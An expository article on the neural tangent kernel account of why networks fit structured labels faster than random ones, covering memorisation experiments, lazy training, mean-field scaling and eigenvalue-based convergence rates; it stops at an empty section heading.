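# Why neural networks fit structured labels faster than random noise: the neural tangent kernel account

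## How much faster do networks fit real labels than random ones?

Neural networks trained by gradient descent can fit almost any labels on their training data, even random ones, but they take longer to fit random labels than real ones. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) account explains this difference mathematically. A very wide network trains almost like a linear model, which fits some patterns of labels quickly and others slowly. According to the NTK account, real labels consist mostly of patterns the network fits quickly, while random labels are spread across all the patterns.

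### Networks, labels and gradient descent

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies to each sum a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most of the parameters are the weights in those sums.

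Training adjusts θ until the network's outputs match the labels in a training set, which consists of n inputs with one label each. If there are two classes, say cats and dogs, the labels can be +1 and −1. The NTK account represents the labelling of a whole dataset as a single label vector y, which lists the n labels in order. A separate test set, not used in training, shows how well the network does on new inputs. A network with perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy has memorised its labels without learning anything that applies to new inputs.

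To adjust θ, one needs a measure of how wrong the network is. Squared loss is the simplest:

L(θ) = ½ × the sum over all training examples of (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

The differences f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, put together in a vector, are the residual. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of L with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

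new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate. In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, θ, which is also its output. The only label is 1, and θ starts at 0. The gradient is then θ − 1. With η = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, which shrinks from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81. With η above 2, each step overshoots the label by more than the previous error, and training diverges.

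Practical training differs from this in two ways that matter for interpreting the experiments. First, it usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Second, image classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability, whereas the theory is easiest to state for squared loss.

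Structured labels depend on the inputs in a regular way, so similar inputs tend to share a label. Random labels have no relation to the inputs.

### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

A matrix turns one vector into another, usually changing both its length and its direction. An eigenvector of the matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The matrix is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i. Every symmetric n-by-n matrix has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any vector with n entries can be split into pieces along them. For instance, (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1). The matrix triples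 the first piece and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (6, 6) + (1, −1) = (7, 5). The squared lengths of the two pieces are 8 and 2, which add up to 10, the squared length of (3, 1). So 80% of the vector's squared length lies along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue.

Suppose the two entries are the labels of two training images. The vector (1, 1) puts both images in the same class, and (1, −1) puts them in different classes. A matrix can stretch the same-class labelling more than the different-class one. The NTK account is based on a symmetric matrix of this kind, with one row and one column for each training example.

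### Fitting labels that mean nothing

The observation that networks fit real labels faster than random ones comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained standard image networks on the true labels, then on copies of the data with random labels, using the same architecture and training settings. They mostly used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

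A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters or about 33 for every training image, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. On the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. Neither run used explicit regularisation (added constraints meant to discourage memorising). AlexNet, an older convolutional design, fitted 99.82% of the random labels, and a plain network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34%. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of random training labels and 99.53% of true ones.

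Zhang and colleagues also altered the images. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all three versions. They began to fit noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

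This work is known mostly for its implications for test accuracy. Statistical learning theory had tried to explain good performance on new data by limits on what a class of models can fit, but these networks could fit even random labels. A retrospective LessWrong essay, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes the result as an effective death knell for complexity measures that ignore the data. The work mentioned training speed only in passing, but a similar argument applies to it. The runs with real and random labels use the same images, network and algorithm, so if one takes longer, the cause must lie in the labels and how they relate to the images.

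Zhang and colleagues called the slowdown on random labels "a small constant factor". They meant it as evidence that random labels are easy to fit, not as a gap that needed a theory. They repeated the phrase when they republished the paper five years later as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021).

They also measured fitting times for partly corrupted labels. They replaced each label, with probability p, by a uniform draw from the ten classes, and varied p from 0 to 1. About one in ten of these draws is correct by chance, so p = 0.5 makes about 45% of the labels wrong. The time to fit rose with the share of corrupted labels. Zhang and colleagues plotted the times for Inception, AlexNet and a one-hidden-layer network but gave no table of numbers. The plot's scale sets the time for true labels at 1 and ends at 4. Hartford,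 in lecture slides on *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, puts the slowdown at 3 times.

On random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly.

Two details of the set-up make the factor of three less reliable than it looks. The learning rate shrank by 5% every epoch, falling to about a fifth of its starting value after 30 epochs. However long a run lasts, its learning rates add up to no more than 20 epochs at the starting rate. A run that needs more epochs therefore takes smaller steps later on, which may inflate the count for random labels. The factor also depends on training without regularisation. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet still fitted the true labels perfectly but failed to converge on random ones.

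### Easy examples and growing datasets

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether training a network on real data differs from training it on noise. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and made two kinds of noisy data. "randX" replaces the images with Gaussian noise, and "randY" keeps the images but gives them random labels.

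In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch on real data, randX and randY. They repeated this 100 times with different starting weights and data orders, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others consistently wrong. On randX, error rates varied between examples no more than a binomial distribution predicts if every example has the same chance of being classified correctly. On randY, they varied more than that but less than on real data. The images therefore still mattered when the labels were random, and Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was using some shared patterns.

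Arpit and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and measured how many epochs networks needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Larger datasets took more epochs for both real data and noise, but the increase was much steeper for noise. They suggested, sensibly, that when labels follow from inputs, a new example mostly repeats what earlier examples have supplied, whereas each noise example has to be memorised separately. Adding hidden units also shortened training more for noise than for real data. The noise in these timing experiments consisted of random images, so the results do not settle how training time grows with dataset size for real photographs with random labels.

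### Measurements from 2026

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, ran the missing comparison. They trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with true labels, with random labels, and with random pixels in place of the images. For each run they recorded the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. The results followed a simple curve in the number of training images n:

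epochs to 95% = a + b/n

The constant b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. The constant a, which is the number of epochs the curve approaches for very large datasets, was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. Setting b at 75,000 gives these approximate times:

| Training images | Epochs, true labels | Epochs, random labels | Ratio |
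|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 1.7 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 2.5 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 3.1 |

On the full dataset, the ratio is close to three, the figure Hartford gave for the original experiments, which were done ten years earlier with a different network. On a sixteenth of the data, it is well under two. The ratio therefore depends on the amount of data, even for one architecture and one set of images.

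The widening ratio fits what Arpit and colleagues found for noise images, but the fall in training time does not. Attri and Guth found that larger datasets needed fewer epochs, even with random labels, and they regard this as unexplained. The unit of time may explain part of the disagreement. Attri and Guth kept the batch size at 108, so an epoch on the full dataset contained about 463 parameter updates, against 29 on the smallest subset. Measured in updates, training time rises with dataset size in both conditions, from roughly 1,000 to 5,500 for true labels and from 1,700 to 16,800 for random ones. But Arpit and colleagues also counted epochs, so the unit cannot explain all of the disagreement. The two groups also used different networks and different criteria for when training was finished.

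The ratio also depends on when training stops. In a separate experiment, Attri and Guth trained twenty networks in each condition on all 50,000 images until the loss was almost zero, or for at most 100 epochs. This took 52.2 minutes of computing for true labels and 90.8 for random labels, a ratio of only 1.7. The cap may have cut some random-label runs short, and the times include evaluation. Still, driving the loss to almost zero takes a long time on true labels too. The curve in n deserves some caution because it summarises one run per setting, and Attri and Guth offer it as a description, not a law.

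The results are less clear for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, where the input is a pair of numbers and the label is the remainder that answers the division. They compared the number of epochs a model needed to fit an equally large set of random labels to 99% training accuracy with the number it needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out examples of the real task. Reaching that accuracy on held-out examples is harder than fitting the training labels.

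Even so, small models solved unseen division problems before models of the same size had memorised random labels. In larger models the order reversed, because memorising sped up more steeply with size than generalising did. The time to memorise depended mostly on the information in the random labels as a fraction of what the model can store. By the fitted formula, labels that take up a tenth of the model's capacity need about 37 epochs, and labels that take up half of it need about 3,100. The "small constant factor" therefore seems specific to networks with plenty of spare capacity.

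The larger models fitted the real training labels first and solved unseen problems only later, so the reversal does not mean that they were slow to fit those labels. Modular arithmetic is also an unusual test of the speed gap. It follows an exact rule, but neighbouring inputs do not in general share an answer, so its labels lack the kind of structure that labels for photographs of cats have. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, even found networks that fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones early in training. This happened on modular arithmetic and in one test on MNIST, when every step used the full training set.

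Networks still fit real labels faster than random ones on ordinary images, and the gradients of individual examples may help explain why. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, compared these gradients on MNIST and found them much more alike among correctly labelled digits than among digits with random labels. A training step that reduces the error on one correctly labelled digit tends to reduce it on others too, and this happens less with random labels. But this is a correlation in one small network. It doesn't explain why there is any gap at all, given that the network can fit either set of labels and starts from the same weights, or why the gap is close to threefold on the whole of CIFAR-10 and less than twofold on a small part of it.

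## Why does a very wide network behave like a linear model while it trains?

A linear model multiplies each of a fixed list of features by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. Its training is easy to predict because the effect of changing one weight on the output never depends on the other weights. In a neural network, this effect depends on the other weights because a first-layer weight acts on the output only through the layers above it, and only through units whose ReLU is not returning zero. But in a very wide network with the usual output scaling, every weight moves so little during training that these effects stay almost constant, so the network trains much like a linear model.

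### One gradient step

For a network with p parameters θ and n training examples, f(θ) is the vector of the n training outputs. The Jacobian J is the n × p matrix whose entry in row i and column q is the derivative of output i with respect to parameter q.

If the parameters change from θ to θ + δ, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new outputs by following the tangent:

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Jδ

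The error of this approximation grows with the square of δ, so it is tiny for a short enough step. For squared loss, the gradient is Jᵀr, where r is the residual and Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped. Gradient descent therefore takes the step δ = −ηJᵀr. Putting this into the expansion gives

f(k+1) ≈ f(k) − ηJJᵀr(k)

where k counts the steps. Subtracting the label vector y from both sides turns outputs into residuals:

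r(k+1) ≈ (I − ηK) r(k), with K = JJᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. K is the kernel matrix, whose size depends only on the number of training examples. In the earlier model whose single parameter is also its output, J = 1 and K = 1, so each step multiplies the residual by 1 − η.

Suppose there are two training examples and K is the matrix from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both outputs start at 0, and η = 0.1. If both labels are 1, the first output rises by 0.2 from its own error and by another 0.1 from the second example's error. The second output rises by the same amount, so the residual goes from (−1, −1) to (−0.7, −0.7). If the labels are 1 and −1, the first output still rises by 0.2 from its own error, but the second example's error lowers it by 0.1, and the residual only goes from (−1, 1) to (−0.9, 0.9). With the same network and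 the same inputs, one step removes 30% of the error for the first pair of labels and 10% for the second.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) starts from the version of this equation for infinitely small steps, in which the residual changes at the rate −K(t)r(t). That version is exact at any width, but K(t) depends on the current weights, which depend on the labels and on all the training so far. Knowing K at the start is therefore not enough to predict what happens later.

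To use the same K at every step, the learning rate must be small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold within each step. The harder condition is that K must stay close to its starting value through the whole of training. If both conditions hold, k steps multiply the starting residual by the same matrix k times:

r(k) ≈ (I − ηK)ᵏ r(0)

The labels enter this formula only through r(0), the starting output minus y. The initial matrix K does not depend on the labels, so if K stays fixed, any difference in training speed between real and random labels must come from how each label vector relates to K.

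There is a model for which K never changes at all. It is the linearised model, which replaces the network by its Taylor expansion around the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + the sum over all parameters of (θ − θ₀) × (derivative of f(x; θ₀) with respect to that parameter)

The residual update is exact for the linearised model. This model is linear in its parameters, but its features are the network's derivatives at its starting weights, and these derivatives depend on the input in a complicated way. The model is therefore a much richer classifier than a weighted sum of pixels.

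### What a kernel entry measures

The entry of K in row i and column j is a sum over all parameters:

Kᵢⱼ = the sum of (derivative of output i) × (derivative of output j)

The kernel entry Kᵢⱼ is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the derivatives of the network's outputs on examples i and j. It is large when the same parameters move both outputs in the same direction. A training step on example j alone, with learning rate η and residual rⱼ, changes the output on example i by −ηKᵢⱼrⱼ. The same sum can be computed for any two inputs, including ones outside the training set, and the resulting function is the neural tangent kernel. For a test image and a training image, it gives how strongly training on the training image affects the prediction for the test image.

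The kernel has a simple form in a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains. Du and colleagues studied this network, and so did Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. With m hidden units, its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) × the sum over units u of sᵤ ReLU(wᵤ·x)

Each sᵤ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Each weight vector wᵤ starts at random Gaussian values and changes during training. The dot product wᵤ·x multiplies the matching entries of wᵤ and x and adds the results. Unit u is active on x if this number is positive. If it is negative, the ReLU returns zero, and small changes to wᵤ don't affect the output for x.

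The derivative of f(x) with respect to wᵤ is therefore sᵤx/√m if the unit is active on x, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs x and x′ and adding over the units removes the signs, since sᵤ² = 1, and leaves

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the share of units active on both x and x′)

As the width grows, this share approaches the probability that a unit with random weights is active on both inputs. A unit is active on x if its weight vector points into the half of space on x's side. For two inputs at an angle φ, the two halves overlap in a wedge that takes up (180° − φ)/360° of all directions. If both inputs have length 1, then x·x′ is the cosine of φ, and the infinite-width kernel is

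K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π)

| Angle between inputs | x·x′ | Share of units active on both | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 13.5° | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

A training step on one image moves the output for another image 13.5 degrees away about 90% as far as it moves the first image's output. At 90 degrees, the step has no effect on the second image's output, although a quarter of the units are active on both images. Beyond 90 degrees, it moves the second output slightly in the opposite direction. Raw pixel values are never negative, so two photographs can be more than 90 degrees apart only after their pixel values are shifted, for example by subtracting the mean.

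In a network of finite width, the share of active units depends on the random initial weights. For inputs 13.5 degrees apart, it typically differs from 0.46 by about 0.05 with 100 units and 0.005 with 10,000. Very wide networks with different random weights therefore begin training with nearly the same kernel.

Deeper networks have a kernel of the same kind, and one can compute it layer by layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the paper that introduced the NTK, give the rule

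new kernel = (kernel of the layers below) × Σ̇ + Σ

Here Σ is the average product of a hidden unit's activations on the two inputs, plus a constant if the network has bias terms. It accounts for training the top layer. Σ̇ is the average product of the slopes of the unit's nonlinearity, and the term containing it accounts for training all the layers below. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so for ReLUs Σ̇ is the share of units active on both inputs. The formula for the two-layer network has only the first term of this rule, because its top layer does not train.

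### Why width keeps the kernel still

In the two-layer network, the inputs never change, so the kernel can change only if units switch between active and inactive. Du and colleagues showed that few units switch.

The output formula contains a factor 1/√m, and so does the gradient for each weight vector wᵤ. At any moment, wᵤ moves at a speed of at most √n/√m times the length of the residual. The residual itself shrinks exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive level, so these speeds add up to a finite distance even if training never stops. That distance is at most

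√n × (length of the starting residual) / (√m × λ₀)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. It is positive as long as no two training inputs point along the same line. The bound depends on the data through n, λ₀ and the starting residual, but a hundred times the width always makes it ten times smaller.

For an input x of length 1, a unit can switch between active and inactive only if wᵤ·x started closer to zero than the distance wᵤ travels. The starting value of wᵤ·x is a standard Gaussian number, so the chance that it lies within a small distance R of zero is about 0.8R. Suppose every weight vector in a network of m units moves by exactly 1/√m. With 10,000 units, the distance is 0.01, so at most about 0.8% of the units, or 80, can switch for a given input. With a million units, about 800 can switch, but they are only 0.08% of the total. The kernel depends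 on the share of active units, so its change also shrinks like 1/√m.

This argument appears circular, because the bound on movement assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays bounded away from zero, which is guaranteed only if the weights do not move far. Du and colleagues resolve this with a proof by contradiction. If the kernel ever drifted too far, some weight vector would have had to travel beyond a certain radius while the eigenvalue was still large enough for the movement bound to hold. For a large enough m, that bound is smaller than the radius, so the kernel never drifts that far.

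A very wide network can fit its labels while its weights hardly move because many small changes to its output add up. At the start, each of the m units makes a contribution of size about 1/√m to the output. These contributions have random signs, so they largely cancel and their total is of order 1. During training, each weight vector moves by about 1/√m, and the factor 1/√m in front of the sum turns this into a change of about 1/m in the unit's contribution. These changes do not cancel, because gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The m changes of size 1/m therefore add up to order 1, which is enough to reach a label of +1 or −1. With 10,000 units, each contribution starts at around 0.01 and changes by around 0.0001.

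Du and colleagues checked the two main steps on 1,000 random points with random Gaussian labels, in networks of several widths. The wider the network, the smaller the share of activations that switched and the smaller the largest movement of any weight vector.

Arora and colleagues start with weights smaller than standard Gaussian ones, so that the output begins near zero and the starting residual is almost exactly −y. This doesn't change the starting kernel, because whether a unit is active depends only on the direction of its weight vector. But smaller weights put every unit closer to its switching point, so the network must be wider to keep the kernel's change within a given limit.

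### The theorems for deep networks

Jacot and colleagues proved the general result for fully connected networks of any depth. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters, not on their particular random values. The kernel then stays at this limit throughout any finite period of training with squared loss.

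The proof that the kernel stays fixed requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues thought smoothness was probably not essential and used ReLUs in their own experiments. The proof also sends the layer widths to infinity one after another. Because it concerns a limit, it gives no error estimate for a network of a particular width. The analysis by Du and colleagues covers only two layers, but it applies to ReLUs, finite widths and unlimited training time. A lemma in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) covers deep ReLU networks with many more parameters than examples. It shows that their outputs and activation patterns change little as long as their weights stay near the starting values.

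Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result of Jacot and colleagues from the kernel to the whole linearised model. They compared the output of a network trained with squared loss, whose hidden layers all have width m, with the output of its linearised model throughout training. For any input of length at most 1, the gap between the two stays within a bound of order 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The same bound holds for the change in the kernel. On 128 MNIST digits, the kernel of a ReLU network with three hidden layers changed even less, by an amount closer to 1/m.

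Their theorem allows gradient descent with steps of ordinary size, provided that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix is positive and the learning rate is below

2 / (largest eigenvalue + smallest eigenvalue)

For the two-example matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1, this threshold would be 0.5.

### Output scale as the underlying cause

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the wide networks in these theorems behave like linear models because of the scale of their output, and that width matters because the usual formulas link it to that scale. They introduced the term "lazy training" for training in which a model stays close to its linearised version throughout.

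A model with one parameter is enough to see why scale matters. Suppose that its output is a distance d from the target, that its first derivative is g and that its second derivative is c. To reach the target, the parameter has to move by about d/g. Over that distance, the first derivative changes by about c × d/g. As a fraction of g, this is cd/g². If the fraction is small, the tangent stays accurate all the way to the target. Chizat and colleagues arrive at the same quantity for models with many parameters by comparing how fast one gradient step lowers the loss with how fast it changes the derivatives. Their condition for lazy training with squared loss is

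κ = (distance to target) × (size of second derivative) / (size of first derivative)² ≪ 1

The sign ≪ means "much less than". The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model with a large κ may still train lazily.

Multiplying a model's output by a constant a multiplies both derivatives by a. The second derivative appears once in κ and the first derivative appears squared, so κ falls in proportion to 1/a, as long as the output starts at zero and the distance to the target stays the same. Take the model

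f(w) = a(w² − 1)

with w starting at 1 and a target of 1. Its output starts at 0, and both its first and its second derivative are 2a at the start, so κ = 1/(2a). The exact solution satisfies w² = 1 + 1/a. The linearised model is 2a(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2a). The kernel is the square of the first derivative, 4a²w².

| a | κ | Solution w | Linearised solution w | Kernel at start | Kernel at end |
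|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.500 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0488 | 1.0500 | 400 | 440 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00499 | 1.00500 | 40,000 | 40,400 |

When a = 1, the kernel doubles during training, and the linearised model reaches a clearly different solution from the original model. When a = 100, the kernel grows by 1% and the two solutions are nearly the same. The model has only one parameter, so width cannot explain this difference.

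The change in the kernel also affects training speed. For a = 1 and a learning rate of 0.025, the first step removes about a tenth of the error, but close to the target each step removes about a fifth. For a = 100, the learning rate has to be 10,000 times smaller to remove a tenth of the error at the start, and the fraction then barely changes. Jacot and colleagues noticed a similar effect in real networks, where narrower networks seemed to converge faster than wide ones, perhaps because the narrower networks' kernels grew during training.

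Chizat and colleagues proved that multiplying the output by a large factor a makes almost any smooth model train like a linear one, provided its output starts at zero. Over a fixed period of training, the distance the parameters move and the gap between the model's output and that of its linearised version both shrink like 1/a as a grows.

Chizat and colleagues also produced lazy training in a network with just 20 hidden units. They trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network to fit 15 points in the plane, with labels generated by another network of three units. Doubling all the weights in such a network quadruples its output, so large starting weights act like a large a. To keep the starting output at zero, they paired each unit with a copy whose output had the opposite sign. The units turned towards the directions of the three label-generating units when the starting weights were small.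 With large starting weights, the units hardly moved, yet the training loss still fell almost to zero.

### Wide networks that still learn features

The criterion also makes clear where width comes in. Consider a network whose output is a sum over m units multiplied by a factor α. If the units' contributions average to zero at the start, Chizat and colleagues show that for large m the expected κ is at most of order

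1/√m + 1/(mα)

The NTK theorems use α = 1/√m. Both terms are then 1/√m, so κ goes to zero as the network gets wider. With α = 1/m, the second term is 1 at every width, so widening the network does not necessarily put it in the lazy regime. For 10,000 units, ignoring constants, the two terms add up to 0.02 in the first case and 1.01 in the second.

Under the mean-field scaling, α = 1/m, the output is an average over the units. To change this average by an amount of order 1, the typical unit has to change by an amount of order 1, however many units there are. The weight vectors therefore move substantially, and many units switch on and off. The kernel changes with them, which is what feature learning means here. The factor 1/m also shrinks each unit's gradient, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to m for these changes to happen in a reasonable time.

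| | NTK scaling, α = 1/√m | Mean-field scaling, α = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output at the start | order 1 | order 1/√m |
| Movement of each weight vector | order 1/√m | order 1 |
| Change in each unit's contribution | order 1/m | order 1/m |
| Relative change in the kernel | goes to zero | order 1 |

An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features. In the mean-field limit, a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of the units' weights moves during training, and the whole run can't be predicted from a fixed matrix K. The choice of scaling can also affect accuracy. In a synthetic task with 100-dimensional inputs and labels from a three-unit network, Chizat and colleagues found that wide networks had test error close to zero with the 1/m scaling but did poorly with the 1/√m scaling.

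Lee and colleagues instead concluded that width is responsible for the linear behaviour, not the particular way of writing the network. They showed that the behaviour appears both with the factor 1/√m written into the network and with the more common practice of using smaller random starting weights in wider layers. But both versions give a starting output of order 1, so the comparison covers only the 1/√m scaling. Chizat and colleagues agree that width produces laziness under that scaling. They argue that it stops doing so when the output scale is different, and the one-parameter model and the 20-unit network show that laziness does not need width.

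In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) derives the frozen kernel in a few lines, then objects that hidden layers staying near their random starting state "cannot be the crux of deep learning". He then asks how a deep network's outputs, starting weights and learning rate should depend on its width if its features are to keep changing at a steady rate. The output needs an extra factor of 1/√m, which gives the mean-field scaling for a two-layer network. With a learning rate that does not depend on width, this recipe is the maximal update parameterization, which Halverson notes practitioners use to preserve feature learning as they scale models up.

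Deep networks with conventional random starting weights approach the lazy regime as all their layers grow wider. Chizat and colleagues accept this, and add that such weights are practically unavoidable in very large networks with more than two layers, because otherwise the initial gradients explode or vanish. But they claim that the wide networks that perform well in practice are still far from that limit.

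## How fast is each part of the labels fitted?

When the kernel matrix K stays fixed, every step of gradient descent multiplies the residual by the same matrix, I − ηK. The residual's components along the n eigenvectors of K therefore shrink towards zero independently, each at its own rate.

### One rate for each eigen-direction

Let v₁, …, vₙ be eigenvectors of K, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. The dot product cᵢ = vᵢ·r measures how much of the residual r lies along vᵢ, and r is the sum of the pieces cᵢvᵢ. Because Kvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, a training step turns the piece cᵢvᵢ into (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢvᵢ. After k steps,

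cᵢ(k) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ cᵢ(0)

The network therefore fits each eigenvector's pattern of labels independently of the others. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how easily the parameters can produce pattern i. Moving the parameters a distance of 1 in the best direction for that pattern changes the outputs by √λᵢ along it. No eigenvalue of K is negative, and if one is zero, the linearised model cannot fit its pattern at all.

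Jacot and colleagues give the same rule in continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small. The piece along direction i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. It falls to 1% of its starting size at t = ln(100)/λᵢ, so a direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long.

Jacot and colleagues tested this on 512 MNIST digits. Using a network of width 10,000, they estimated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The eigenvalues are small because the loss averages over the examples. The rule gives times of about 100, 4,300 and 5,900 for the three directions. They then set a target that differed from the network's starting output only along the direction with eigenvalue 0.00108, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs should move to the target in a straight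 line. The wider the network, the less its outputs strayed from that line and the closer its progress was to the predicted exponential.

### The learning rate and the slowest direction

A piece of the residual shrinks only if 1 − ηλᵢ lies between −1 and 1. For this to hold in every direction, the learning rate must satisfy

η < 2/λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Above this limit, training diverges.

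The fastest direction therefore limits the speed of all the others. With η = 1/λ_max, the network fits the top direction in one step, but the error along the slowest direction shrinks only by a factor of 1 − λ_min/λ_max per step. Reducing that error to 1% takes about ln(100) × λ_max/λ_min steps, and even the best constant learning rate only halves this number. Jacot and colleagues encountered this problem when they gave the bias parameters ten times more influence. The top direction on MNIST is nearly constant, so it raises or lowers the outputs for all digits together, which a bias does easily. The gap between the first and second eigenvalues grew about tenfold, which made training harder.

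### A formula for the training error

One can bound the training time using the smallest eigenvalue alone. Du and colleagues did this in their convergence proof. So did Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, who wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For a very wide two-layer network with a smooth nonlinearity and starting outputs of zero, Zhu proved that

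(length of the residual at time t)² ≤ (length of y)² × e^(−λ₀t/2)

where λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix. The labels enter only through the length of y, which is √n for any labels of +1 and −1. The bound is therefore the same for real and random labels, and cannot explain why one set takes longer.

Bounds based on the smallest eigenvalue are also very loose in practice. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, but the bound stayed almost flat over the whole run. A formula that used all the eigenvalues followed the measured loss closely, although it relies on an observed relation between the starting residual and the spectrum.

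Arora and colleagues had already proved a result that does depend on the labels. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the two-layer ReLU network whose first layer alone trains. It requires a positive smallest eigenvalue, small starting weights, a small learning rate and a very large width. With high probability over the starting weights, the training error after any number of steps k is then

length of residual = √( sum over i of (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)² ) ± ε

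The term (vᵢ·y)² is the part of the label vector's squared length that lies along direction i. The factor (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ is the fraction of that part left after k steps, and the exponent is 2k because these are squared lengths. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the residual is the square root of the sum of the remaining parts.

The error ε does not shrink during training, so the formula is not useful once its predicted error is below ε. Part of ε comes from the network's starting output, which the formula treats as zero, and the rest comes from the network's finite width.

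Starting outputs of ordinary size would make it harder to compare labels, because they add the same random vector to the residual whatever the labels are. Arora and colleagues therefore scaled the starting weights down by a factor of 100 in their experiments, which makes a typical starting output about 0.007, compared with labels of +1 and −1. Zhu instead pairs every hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight, so the network's starting outputs are exactly zero.

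Arora and colleagues tested the slowest rate by taking 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST and constructing labels that lay entirely along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. Gradient descent converged slowly on these labels, as the theorem predicts, and the same happened on CIFAR-10.

Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, extended the rates to deep networks with convolutional and residual layers, and to inputs outside the training set. Their result requires a smooth nonlinearity, holds up to a chosen stopping time, and is most precise for the directions with large eigenvalues. They also plotted the spectra of two networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Both had a few very large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones, so some directions can be fitted much faster than others.

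### Ten inputs in two clusters

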